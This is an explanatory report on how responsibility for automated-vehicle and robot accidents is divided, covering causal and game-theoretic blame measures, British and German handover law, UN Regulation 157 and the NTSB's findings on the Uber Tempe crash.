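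But the feeling is poor evidence of who was responsible. In the last video nobody could have prevented the crash, and a participant with six useless options had no more control over it than a participant with one. A firm could also exploit the result by adding a useless second button to make its supervisors feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

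### From "but for" to degrees of responsibility

Lawyers commonly start with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A failure to act can count too. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes a car with a human driver, a driving assistant and an obstacle detector. If there is an obstacle, the car crashes unless the driver or the assistant brakes. When the driver is distracted, the assistant brakes only if the detector sends a signal. If the driver is distracted and the detector fails to signal an obstacle, the car crashes. A signal would have prevented the crash, and so would braking by the assistant or the driver. All three failures are therefore but-for causes, and the test does not rank them.

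When two failures overlap, the but-for test can count neither as a cause. To reduce false alarms, firm C might use two overseers and stop the robot only if both raise an alarm. Suppose the policy proposes to drive into a pedestrian and both overseers stay silent. One alarm would not have stopped the robot, so neither overseer's silence is a but-for cause of the collision. Each maker could truthfully argue that its overseer's silence made no difference.

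Legal scholars address such cases with Richard Wright's NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with a definition of causation from computer science. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The dangerous proposal and one overseer's silence were together enough to cause the collision, so each overseer's silence counts as a cause.

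In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned a similar idea into a number. A party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's act. A party whose act was not a cause at all scores 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the winner, so each voter scores 1/6.

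For the robot, consider two cases:

- **One overseer.** The policy proposes a dangerous action and the overseer stays silent. A safe proposal or an alarm would have prevented the collision, so the agent and the overseer each score 1.
- **Two overseers that must agree.** The policy proposes a dangerous action and both overseers stay silent. A safe proposal would still have been enough, so the agent scores 1. One overseer's alarm would have mattered only if the other had also raised one, so *k* is 1 and each overseer scores 1/2.

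Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. However, the scores are not shares, since they add up to 2 in both cases. Chockler and Halpern also note that their definitions ignore intentions and the alternatives open to a person, both of which seem necessary for a moral judgement.

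### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost, gives shares that add up to the whole. For each order in which the parties could correct their behaviour one at a time, the party whose correction finally prevents the accident receives all the blame. A party's Shapley value is its average share of the blame over every possible order.

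With one overseer there are two orders, and whoever comes first prevents the accident, so the agent and the overseer get 1/2 each. With two overseers that must agree, there are six:

| Order of corrections | Who prevents the accident |
|---|---|
| Agent, overseer 1, overseer 2 | Agent |
| Agent, overseer 2, overseer 1 | Agent |
| Overseer 1, agent, overseer 2 | Agent |
| Overseer 2, agent, overseer 1 | Agent |
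| Overseer 1, overseer 2, agent | Overseer 2 |
| Overseer 2, overseer 1, agent | Overseer 1 |

The agent therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each overseer gets 1/6.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) shows one advantage of this approach with an example in which players 1 and 3 could together have changed the outcome, and so could players 2 and 3. Chockler and Halpern's method gives each player a responsibility of 1/2, although player 3 is needed in both pairs. The Shapley value takes every such group into account and gives player 3 four times as much responsibility as either of the others.

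Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply the Shapley value to teams of agents that make a series of decisions. The quantity they divide is the gap between the team's expected performance and the best it could achieve. They compare several ways of dividing it, including marginal contribution, which blames each party for the improvement it could have made alone, and the Banzhaf index, which is like the Shapley value but gives every group of other parties equal weight. Here are the results for the two robot cases, with a score of 1 for preventing the accident:

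| Method | One overseer: agent | One overseer: overseer | Two that must agree: agent | Two that must agree: each overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

With two overseers, the Banzhaf shares add up to 1.25. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this over-blaming. The Shapley value avoids it. It is the only method that always distributes exactly the whole loss, treats parties with equal contributions equally, and makes each party's blame depend only on its contributions and rise with them.

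The Shapley value has a flaw, however. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can assign a party more blame after that party improves the team's performance. Suppose the robot scores 4 points out of 10. With firm A's current policy, the best possible overseer would raise the score to 6. With firm B's current overseer, the best possible policy would raise it to 10. Of the 6 missing points, the Shapley value assigns 5 to firm A and 1 to firm B. Firm B then installs a more cautious overseer that stops the robot at every junction. The score rises to 5, but with this overseer even the best policy could not raise it further. Firm B's blame rises from 1 point to 3, and firm A's falls from 5 to 2, although firm A has changed nothing.

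Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both flaws but leaves some of the loss unassigned. They also argue that a party should not get more blame just because the investigator has incomplete information about its behaviour. They name this requirement after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this requirement, firm B would not get more blame just because firm C had lost half the logs.

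### Why the numbers do not settle who should pay

A party's score can depend on whether another party also failed. If two overseers must agree and only one stays silent, its degree of responsibility is 1 and its Shapley value is 1/2. If the other is silent too, the first overseer's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2 and its Shapley value to 1/6. The first overseer did the same thing in both cases, so its maker should not owe less because a competitor's product was also bad.

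The scores for the same accident also depend on how the investigator models it. Suppose firm B made both overseers in the two-overseer case, and the Shapley shares determine how much each party pays toward a pedestrian's loss of €90,000. If the model treats each overseer as a separate party, firm B owes two shares of 1/6, or €30,000 in total. If it treats firm B as one party that could have corrected both overseers, there are only two parties, each with a half share, and firm B owes €45,000.

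Chockler and Halpern give an example of the same problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a simple model, Suzy's throw is responsible to degree 1/2, because Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is responsible to degree 1. A similar problem could arise with the robot when the plastic bag blows past. If firm B's overseer brakes for the bag half a second before firm A's policy would have, the overseer is responsible for the cyclist's injury to degree 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the model records which command reached the brakes.

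Better logs would help a court establish the facts, but they would not remove this difficulty. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that tracking where an AI agent's actions come from can make responsibility "computable". However, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains that several causal models can fit the same behaviour equally well and still give different answers about what would have happened if one party had acted differently. In the paper's simulated card games, correcting two flaws in the standard definition of a cause shifted the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method.

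Someone must also decide what counts as normal. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison only because the antidote is there. Under the usual definitions, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, because the poison would have killed the victim without it. That seems wrong, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. One remedy is to treat poison without the antidote as abnormal and rule that situation out.

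A policy trained with an overseer can behave rather like the assassin. If it proposes 1.5 metres per second next to pedestrians only because the overseer corrected such proposals throughout training, a policy trained alone might never have proposed that speed. We should therefore hesitate to credit the overseer with saving a pedestrian each time it corrects one of these proposals.

Judgements about normality can also change the scores in the two-overseer case. Each overseer scores 1/2 only because we can imagine the other raising an alarm. Suppose the collision happened in fog and the second overseer's specification excluded fog. If we rule out an alarm from the second overseer as abnormal, the first overseer's score drops to 0. The first overseer's score then depends on a specification that the second overseer's maker wrote, possibly with legal advice.

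None of these scores reflects what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If none knows who has the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

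In the robot example, suppose firm B is about to make its overseer less strict. Its engineers believe there is a 10% chance that the policy relies on the overseer. If it does, the change will cause a collision, with degree of responsibility 1. If it doesn't, the change is harmless, so firm B's degree of blame is 0.1. But if a routine test would have shown that the policy relies on the overseer, a court could judge firm B by what it should have known, which would raise its degree of blame to 1. Chockler and Halpern's formula works with either set of beliefs, so lawyers would still have to argue about which to use.

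Courts divide responsibility into percentages under the doctrine of comparative fault. The percentages add up to 100, like Shapley shares, but a judge or jury reaches them by weighing how careless each party was as well as how much its conduct contributed to the harm. In the two-overseer case, a court might find that firm A had trained and tested its policy with proper care, and assign it no share for negligence despite its Shapley share of 2/3. The court might instead blame a manager at firm C, who is not part of the Shapley calculation, for requiring the two overseers to agree even though tests had shown that both often missed pedestrians at night.

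Comparative fault is less predictable than a formula because two juries could reach different percentages on the same evidence. An expert witness could still use the formulas to test a claim. If a firm's score is zero under every reasonable model of the accident, the case that it caused the harm is weak. If the score changes from one model to another, the court can ask the experts which assumption causes the change.

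## Who answers when an automated car hands control back to its driver?

A driver who wants to know beforehand when it is all right to look away from the road can't rely on the percentages of fault a jury assigns after a crash. Lawmakers in Britain and Germany have tried to settle the question in advance for one kind of handover, where an automated car asks the person in the driving seat to take over. The difficult part is the ten seconds or so after the request, when the car is about to give up control and the person has not yet taken it.

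### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. The Teslas in the crashes that later reached the courts were Level 2 cars. A Level 3 car does all of the driving in limited conditions but still needs what *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) calls a "fallback-ready user". A Level 4 car doesn't need one within its permitted conditions, because it brings itself to a safe stop if it can't continue.

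Level 3 therefore relies on the attention of a driver who is allowed to stop paying attention. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), which led to the British legislation, describes a "problem of passivity". People find it harder to monitor a task than to do it, and they respond poorly to events once their minds wander. The commissions concluded that the law should not blame such people for failing to notice a problem, and that it should clearly distinguish cars that require attention from cars that don't.

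### When the person in the driving seat is immune

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 draws that line without using the SAE levels. The government authorises particular features of a car, such as a motorway pilot, if the car can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road in order to intervene. Some features need a "user-in-charge", which section 46 defines as an individual who is in the car and in position to control it, but is not controlling it, while the feature is on.

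Section 47 protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light by itself, the user has committed no offence. But section 49 treats the user as the driver for other purposes, so they must still be sober, hold a licence and make sure children wear seat belts, even if the user climbs into the back seat.

The car can end the immunity by issuing a transition demand, which gives the user a fixed period to take control. Section 7 tells the government to write rules designed to secure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

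- anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the period is long enough for the user to prepare and take over;
- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives a further alert when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with a user who has not taken over.

Under section 48(1), the immunity ends once the car has issued a demand that complies with the rules and the period has run out. A silent demand should therefore not end the immunity of a user who is looking out of the side window. Ignoring a valid demand is not in itself an offence. The Law Commissions explain that a user commits no offence if the car parks itself legally at the roadside, but may be guilty of careless driving or of stopping unnecessarily if it stops in a live motorway lane.

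Section 48(2) restores the immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive user. For example, the rules might require the car to slow down gradually with its hazard lights on. If it instead swerves into the next lane, the user is not criminally liable for the swerve, even though they should have taken over.

A user who does take over may already be in danger. In the commissions' example, a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and the user takes the wheel but cannot avoid a collision. Section 47(3) protects the user if the offence results from something the car did earlier, unless it also results from the user driving worse than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances. This should stop a carmaker from shifting the blame to the user by handing over control a second before impact, which would be a clear case of the moral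 crumple zone that Elish described.

But suppose the period is ten seconds, and the user takes over at second 8 and collides with something at second 12 because of an earlier mistake by the car. Section 48(1) withdraws the immunity for any act after the period has ended, with no express exception for a user who took over in time. Read literally, it would remove the protection at second 10. That would defeat the purpose of section 47(3), so a court would probably look for a narrower reading.

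Under the Act, a police direction can also pass to the user. If an officer signals the car to stop, the car can immediately issue a transition demand and tell the user what the officer wants. The direction binds the user when they take control or the transition period ends, whichever comes first.

### Who has to prove what

Under section 51, someone who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no valid demand had expired. A user who says that the car mishandled the aftermath of a demand need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

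That difference seems fair, since an ordinary motorist cannot be expected to know how the car should have behaved. But even the first burden could be hard to meet without the car's data. If the user says the motorway pilot was on, but a police officer saw them holding the wheel after the crash, the log may be the only good evidence of whether it was. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that cars record when the system switches on and off and where any detected collision happens, and that the responsible firm make relevant data available to users and insurers.

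### The firm that answers for the driving

That firm is the authorised self-driving entity. Under section 6 of the Act, the government must make rules to ensure that every authorised car always has one. It may be the carmaker, the software developer or a partnership between them. Its general duty is to ensure that the car continues to meet the self-driving test. It must also have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job.

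A car driving itself commits a "traffic infraction" if a person driving the same way would have committed an offence. A regulator can then act against the firm. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the sanctions include fines, compliance notices, and suspending or withdrawing the car's authorisation. The department also plans for independent inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame, as inspectors already do for aircraft and trains.

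The firm's liability differs from the driver's. The Law Commissions wanted the regulator to find out why the car broke the rule before choosing a sanction, so the firm would not automatically be fined, as a motorist would, if its car stopped in a box junction. The firm faces prosecution if it misleads regulators about safety or ignores a statutory notice. But driving that would send a human to prison may lead only to regulatory action when software is driving. A bereaved family might find that hard to accept, although regulatory action may do more to prevent the next crash than convicting an engineer would.

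### How much of the British law is in force

Very little of the UK's law on automated vehicles is in force. The official text, with changes up to 12 June 2026, lists the rules on authorisation, transition demands and the user's immunity as not yet in force. *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Until then, anyone in the driving seat of a car with a hands-free motorway feature is still its driver, with no special immunity.

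Some parts are already in force. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered the software that controls its motion. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Restrictions on marketing driver-assistance systems as self-driving will take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

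The length of the transition period is still undecided. The Act does not specify one, and the government's draft safety principles do not cover the return of control to a user. The UK Government's *Automated Vehicles* leaves that to other rules. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the department's call for evidence raises the idea of a minimum interval.

### The German duty to stay alert

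Germany has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017, although carmakers have withdrawn some of their systems. Under section 1a of its Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, or StVG), a person who switches on the automation and uses it to drive is still the driver, even when they are not steering. The system must also recognise when the person needs to take over and alert them with enough time to spare.

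Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must remain ready to notice when they are needed. They must take over without undue delay if the system issues a takeover request, or if they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

British law has no equivalent of the second duty. The Law Commissions considered it and thought it demanded too much of someone who had been told they need not watch the road. They pointed out that even fully attentive drivers often fail to cope with a burst tyre, and that a user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. In their view, a car is self-driving only if it is safe enough when its user responds to nothing except a proper transition demand.

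The German rule has some merit. If smoke is pouring from the bonnet and the sensors have missed it, the driver may be the only one able to act, and it would be strange to excuse a driver who saw the smoke and went back to watching a film. But what counts as obvious depends on where the driver is entitled to look. Someone reading a message may not notice fog that is obvious through the windscreen, and after a crash people will be tempted to assume that the driver should have seen it. A fair court would have to ask what would catch the attention of a driver who was lawfully looking elsewhere.

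In a civil claim, section 18 of the StVG presumes that the driver was at fault unless they prove otherwise. To provide evidence, section 63a requires the car to store the time and its position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system malfunctions. After an accident, the car's keeper must make the data available to others who need it for a claim. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or three years if the car was in an accident.

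### Who pays the victim first

In both countries the victim can usually go straight to an insurer, and the argument about the handover comes later. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires an automated car's insurer to compensate anyone injured in an accident the car causes while driving itself. As the Law Commissions explain, victims do not have to prove fault. The insurer can then recover its money from anyone else who is legally liable, such as a carmaker whose software was defective.

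The user-in-charge can also claim for their own injuries, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when they shouldn't have. If the user has taken over and then drives carelessly into somebody, the ordinary rules apply. The victim must prove negligence, and the motor insurer pays. The same company may well pay whether the car or a person was driving, but the victim has more to prove if it was a person.

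In Germany, the car's keeper, who is usually its owner, is strictly liable whether a person or the system was driving. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that the 2017 reform doubled the maximum liability for highly and fully automated driving to €10 million for personal injury and €2 million for property damage. The keeper must have liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The driver, who is presumed negligent, may also be liable, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defect. Someone injured in the driving seat is generally worse off than in Britain, because the keeper's strict liability does not cover harm to people who were operating the car.

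A German insurer that has paid a claim can also try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If it pays €300,000 to an injured cyclist and believes the car alerted the driver too late, it still has to show a defect, which may mean proving how much sooner a properly designed car would have done so. If it fails, the cost stays with the insurer and, through premiums, with motorists. The cyclist is compensated either way, but the firm that could improve the software may not bear the loss.

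### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The ten-second figure comes from UN Regulation 157, the technical standard for automated lane keeping on motorways. It first covered speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must monitor whether the driver is available, for instance by tracking blinks and head movements. If it needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, and within four seconds it must step up the warning and add a physical signal such as a vibration.

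If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the takeover demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It can begin the manoeuvre sooner if the car or the system has a severe failure, and it must brake or swerve at any time if a collision is imminent. The ten seconds are not a legal grace period for the driver, and a driver in Germany who spends nine seconds finishing an email before responding has probably delayed too long.

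### What the rules of June 2026 add

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two texts on automated driving in general, including cars that need no fallback user. One is a Global Technical Regulation, and the other, UN Regulation 185, lets countries recognise each other's car approvals. Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written case for the car's safety and its monitoring of cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human and store safety-relevant data.

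For handovers, the main addition is a general duty to check the person as well as warn them. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a feature with a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before transferring control. If the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also have cars record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. That would help a court see what a driver faced on taking over, but if the demand to take over lasts ten seconds, the recording could miss the first few.

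Neither text binds carmakers yet. The United Nations issued a notice on 30 July 2026 under which Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation applies through national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each signatory is expected to start bringing some or all of it into its own rules, and to give notice if it cannot.

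These technical standards leave compensation and criminal guilt to each country. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA wants the fallback user's role to be the same across regulatory frameworks and says responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Britain's Act largely meets the second demand. German law meets it less fully, because drivers there have duties even before the car prompts them to take over.

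### How long people need

Ten seconds is a compromise rather than a measured limit. The Law Commissions noted reviews suggesting it might be enough, but they saw no clear evidence and wanted each firm to justify the time it chose. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Average takeover times ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds, with an overall mean of just under three. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet, and less time when the situation was urgent.

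Many of the experiments behind the three-second figure confronted people with a sudden hazard, so they had to act at once. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, instead let 26 drivers in a simulator take over at their own pace when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest could presumably have been faster in an emergency, but the range suggests that some people will take more than ten seconds if they feel no danger.

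How quickly a driver takes over is also a poor measure of safety. The driver has to notice the demand, look at the road, understand it, choose an action and steady the car, so touching the wheel is only part of taking over. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds before a hazard. Those with less time decided faster but generally drove worse. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* likewise notes that quick responses can go with smaller safety margins and abrupt braking. Its participants sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, because long periods with little to do make people sleepy and less ready to take over.

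The law, by contrast, has to set a moment when responsibility passes to the driver. A British user who grabs the wheel after two seconds stops being the user-in-charge, even if they haven't yet understood what is happening on the road. Section 47(3) then compares them with a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Much will depend on whether courts treat the user's lawful distraction two seconds earlier as one of those circumstances. If they don't, the user would be in a better legal position after leaving the car in control for the full ten seconds, even when taking over sooner would be safer.

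One remedy would be to adjust the period to the driver, which is the subject of *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). A drowsy driver might get 15 seconds and an alert driver seven. But in Britain the immunity would then end at a different time for each driver, so the car would have to tell the driver how long they had and keep a record of it.

### From demand to crash, second by second

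In this invented example, a car drives itself along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) while the person in the driving seat reads on the car's screen. Smoke from a grass fire drifts across the road. The transition period is ten seconds, and the British Act is fully in force. Each row shows who would answer for the driving if the car caused a crash at that point.

| Second | What happens | Britain | Germany |
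|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Smoke covers the road, but the car has not asked for help. | The user is immune. The authorised firm answers to the regulator. | The driver may be at fault if the smoke was obvious even to someone reading. |
| 0 | The car issues a demand with a light and a tone. | The user is still immune, and the car must keep driving safely. | The driver must take over without undue delay, but has had no time to react. |
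| 4 | The seat vibrates. The person carries on reading. | No change. | The driver is probably at fault for continuing to read. |
| 10 | The period ends. The car gives a last alert and starts to brake at 2.5 m/s². | The immunity ends. | The driver is late and has to show a good excuse. |
| 20 | The car is stationary in its lane with its hazard lights on. | The user may be guilty of stopping on the motorway or of careless driving. | The driver is presumed to be at fault. |
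| 22 | A van runs into the back of the car, and the van's passenger is hurt. | The user may answer for the stop, and the van's driver for failing to avoid it. | The same two people may answer, and both vehicles' keepers are strictly liable. |

The car travels 250 metres during the transition period and another 125 while braking. The two countries differ most in the first ten seconds of the demand, when continuing to read carries no legal risk in Britain but a growing one in Germany. By second 22 the two countries' answers are similar. Even after the British user loses immunity, the prosecution still has to prove an ordinary driving offence.

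Small changes to the facts can change who is to blame. If the hazard lights failed and the van's driver couldn't see the car in the smoke, the British user could rely on section 48(2), and the regulator would turn to the authorised firm. If the person had a heart attack at second 3, a German driver could probably rebut the presumption of fault. The Law Commissions considered the existing law on medical emergencies at the wheel unsatisfactory and recommended a specific defence for Scotland.

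Courts could also have trouble establishing the timing of a crash. The recorder in UN Regulation 157 logs demands, takeovers and minimum risk manoeuvres, but its timestamps need only be accurate to within a second. If the car hit something half a second after the period ended, the recorded time might not show whether the user was still immune. But the regulation requires the log to preserve the order of events with the same timestamp, so a court could at least see whether the final alert came before the impact.

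### When the fallback is another machine

Some of these rules would also work where one machine hands control to another. Suppose firm A's driving policy on the delivery robot could call on a separate backup controller in situations it could not handle. The conditions in section 7 would make a sensible specification. The backup must be able to receive the request and have time to act on it, the policy must keep the robot safe until the backup takes over, and the robot must do something safe if the backup doesn't respond. The robot would also need to log the request and the time control was transferred.

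Unlike a driver who has been reading a book, a backup controller doesn't need time to shift its attention, but it still needs room to brake. If firm A's policy requests a takeover when the robot is already too close to a pedestrian to stop, firm A should be responsible for that. The same principle protects a driver who is handed control of a car already going the wrong way down a one-way street.

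The case for giving that protection to Firm B's emergency-stop overseer is weaker, because the overseer's job is to watch, whereas a user-in-charge may look away. If the overseer takes control too late to avoid the pedestrian, we should ask why it didn't act sooner. The German duty to respond to obvious circumstances therefore suits an overseer rather well, though it is hard on a person who is allowed to read. Firm B can specify in advance which circumstances its product must recognise and test whether it does.

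The rule that responsibility moves when a deadline passes is harder to apply when the backup is a controller rather than a person. A person who ignores a demand to take over may have been careless, and the threat of prosecution might make the next person pay attention. If a backup controller fails to respond, it has malfunctioned, so we have to ask who built it, who tested it and who chose to rely on it. British law's single authorised firm would help, because the regulator could hold one company to account for the whole robot and leave firms A and B to divide the cost by contract.

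Firm C's remote supervisor falls outside the immunity too, since a user-in-charge has to be inside the vehicle. For cars without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Germany requires a "technical supervisor" who monitors a Level 4 car and deactivates it if necessary. CMS explains that this person is not legally a driver and so is not presumed negligent as a driver would be, but may be liable under ordinary tort law. Both approaches suit firm C better than treating an employee who supervises several robots on a screen as the driver of each.

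Both countries' handover rules also assume that a vehicle can reduce the danger by stopping. That is usually just about true of a car on a motorway, but not of a robot on tram tracks, which has to move again quickly. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how vehicles resume driving after such a stop, finds that existing regulations and mandatory standards describe how to reach a minimal risk condition but do not specify in detail how to leave it. So if the policy, the overseer or the supervisor restarts the robot and it hits a cyclist, a court will have little guidance on which of them should have checked that the way was clear.

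## What have courts decided after crashes in which a driver and automation shared control?

Few crashes of this kind lead to a verdict. Tesla has faced many lawsuits over crashes, but judges often dismiss them or the company settles, as Fortune (2025) reported. In one of the two main US cases, the driver of an Uber test car pleaded guilty to a crime and prosecutors did not charge Uber. In the other, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash that happened while the driver was looking for a dropped phone. Britain's planned immunity for users of self-driving cars would not have covered either driver, because both were supposed to be watching the road.

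### What Uber's car detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

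| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
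| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around it; the system holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The system predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions. But whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. The software also didn't allow for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, since its driver training covered jaywalkers, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

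### Why neither braking system stopped the car

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The car did not alert Vasquez when the delay began.

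After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20. But if the braking had built up only at the permitted rate, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. So removing the delay would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed that limit, as it later did.

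The car had a second automatic braking system, fitted by Volvo at the factory. It could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, so it was an overseer in the sense used here. It worked when a person was driving, but switching on Uber's system turned it off. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

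Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Those results may overstate how well Volvo's system would have performed, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at or just above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

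By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to other frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, so the conflict was solvable. The NTSB criticized Uber for switching off Volvo's system without replacing all of its functions. That seems fairer than saying Uber should have left the system on, since two systems competing for the brakes could also have been dangerous.

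### What happened to Uber and its driver

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones.

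The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of protection against their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Volvo's braking would probably also have prevented it. Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision to run without that braking therefore both pass the but-for test.

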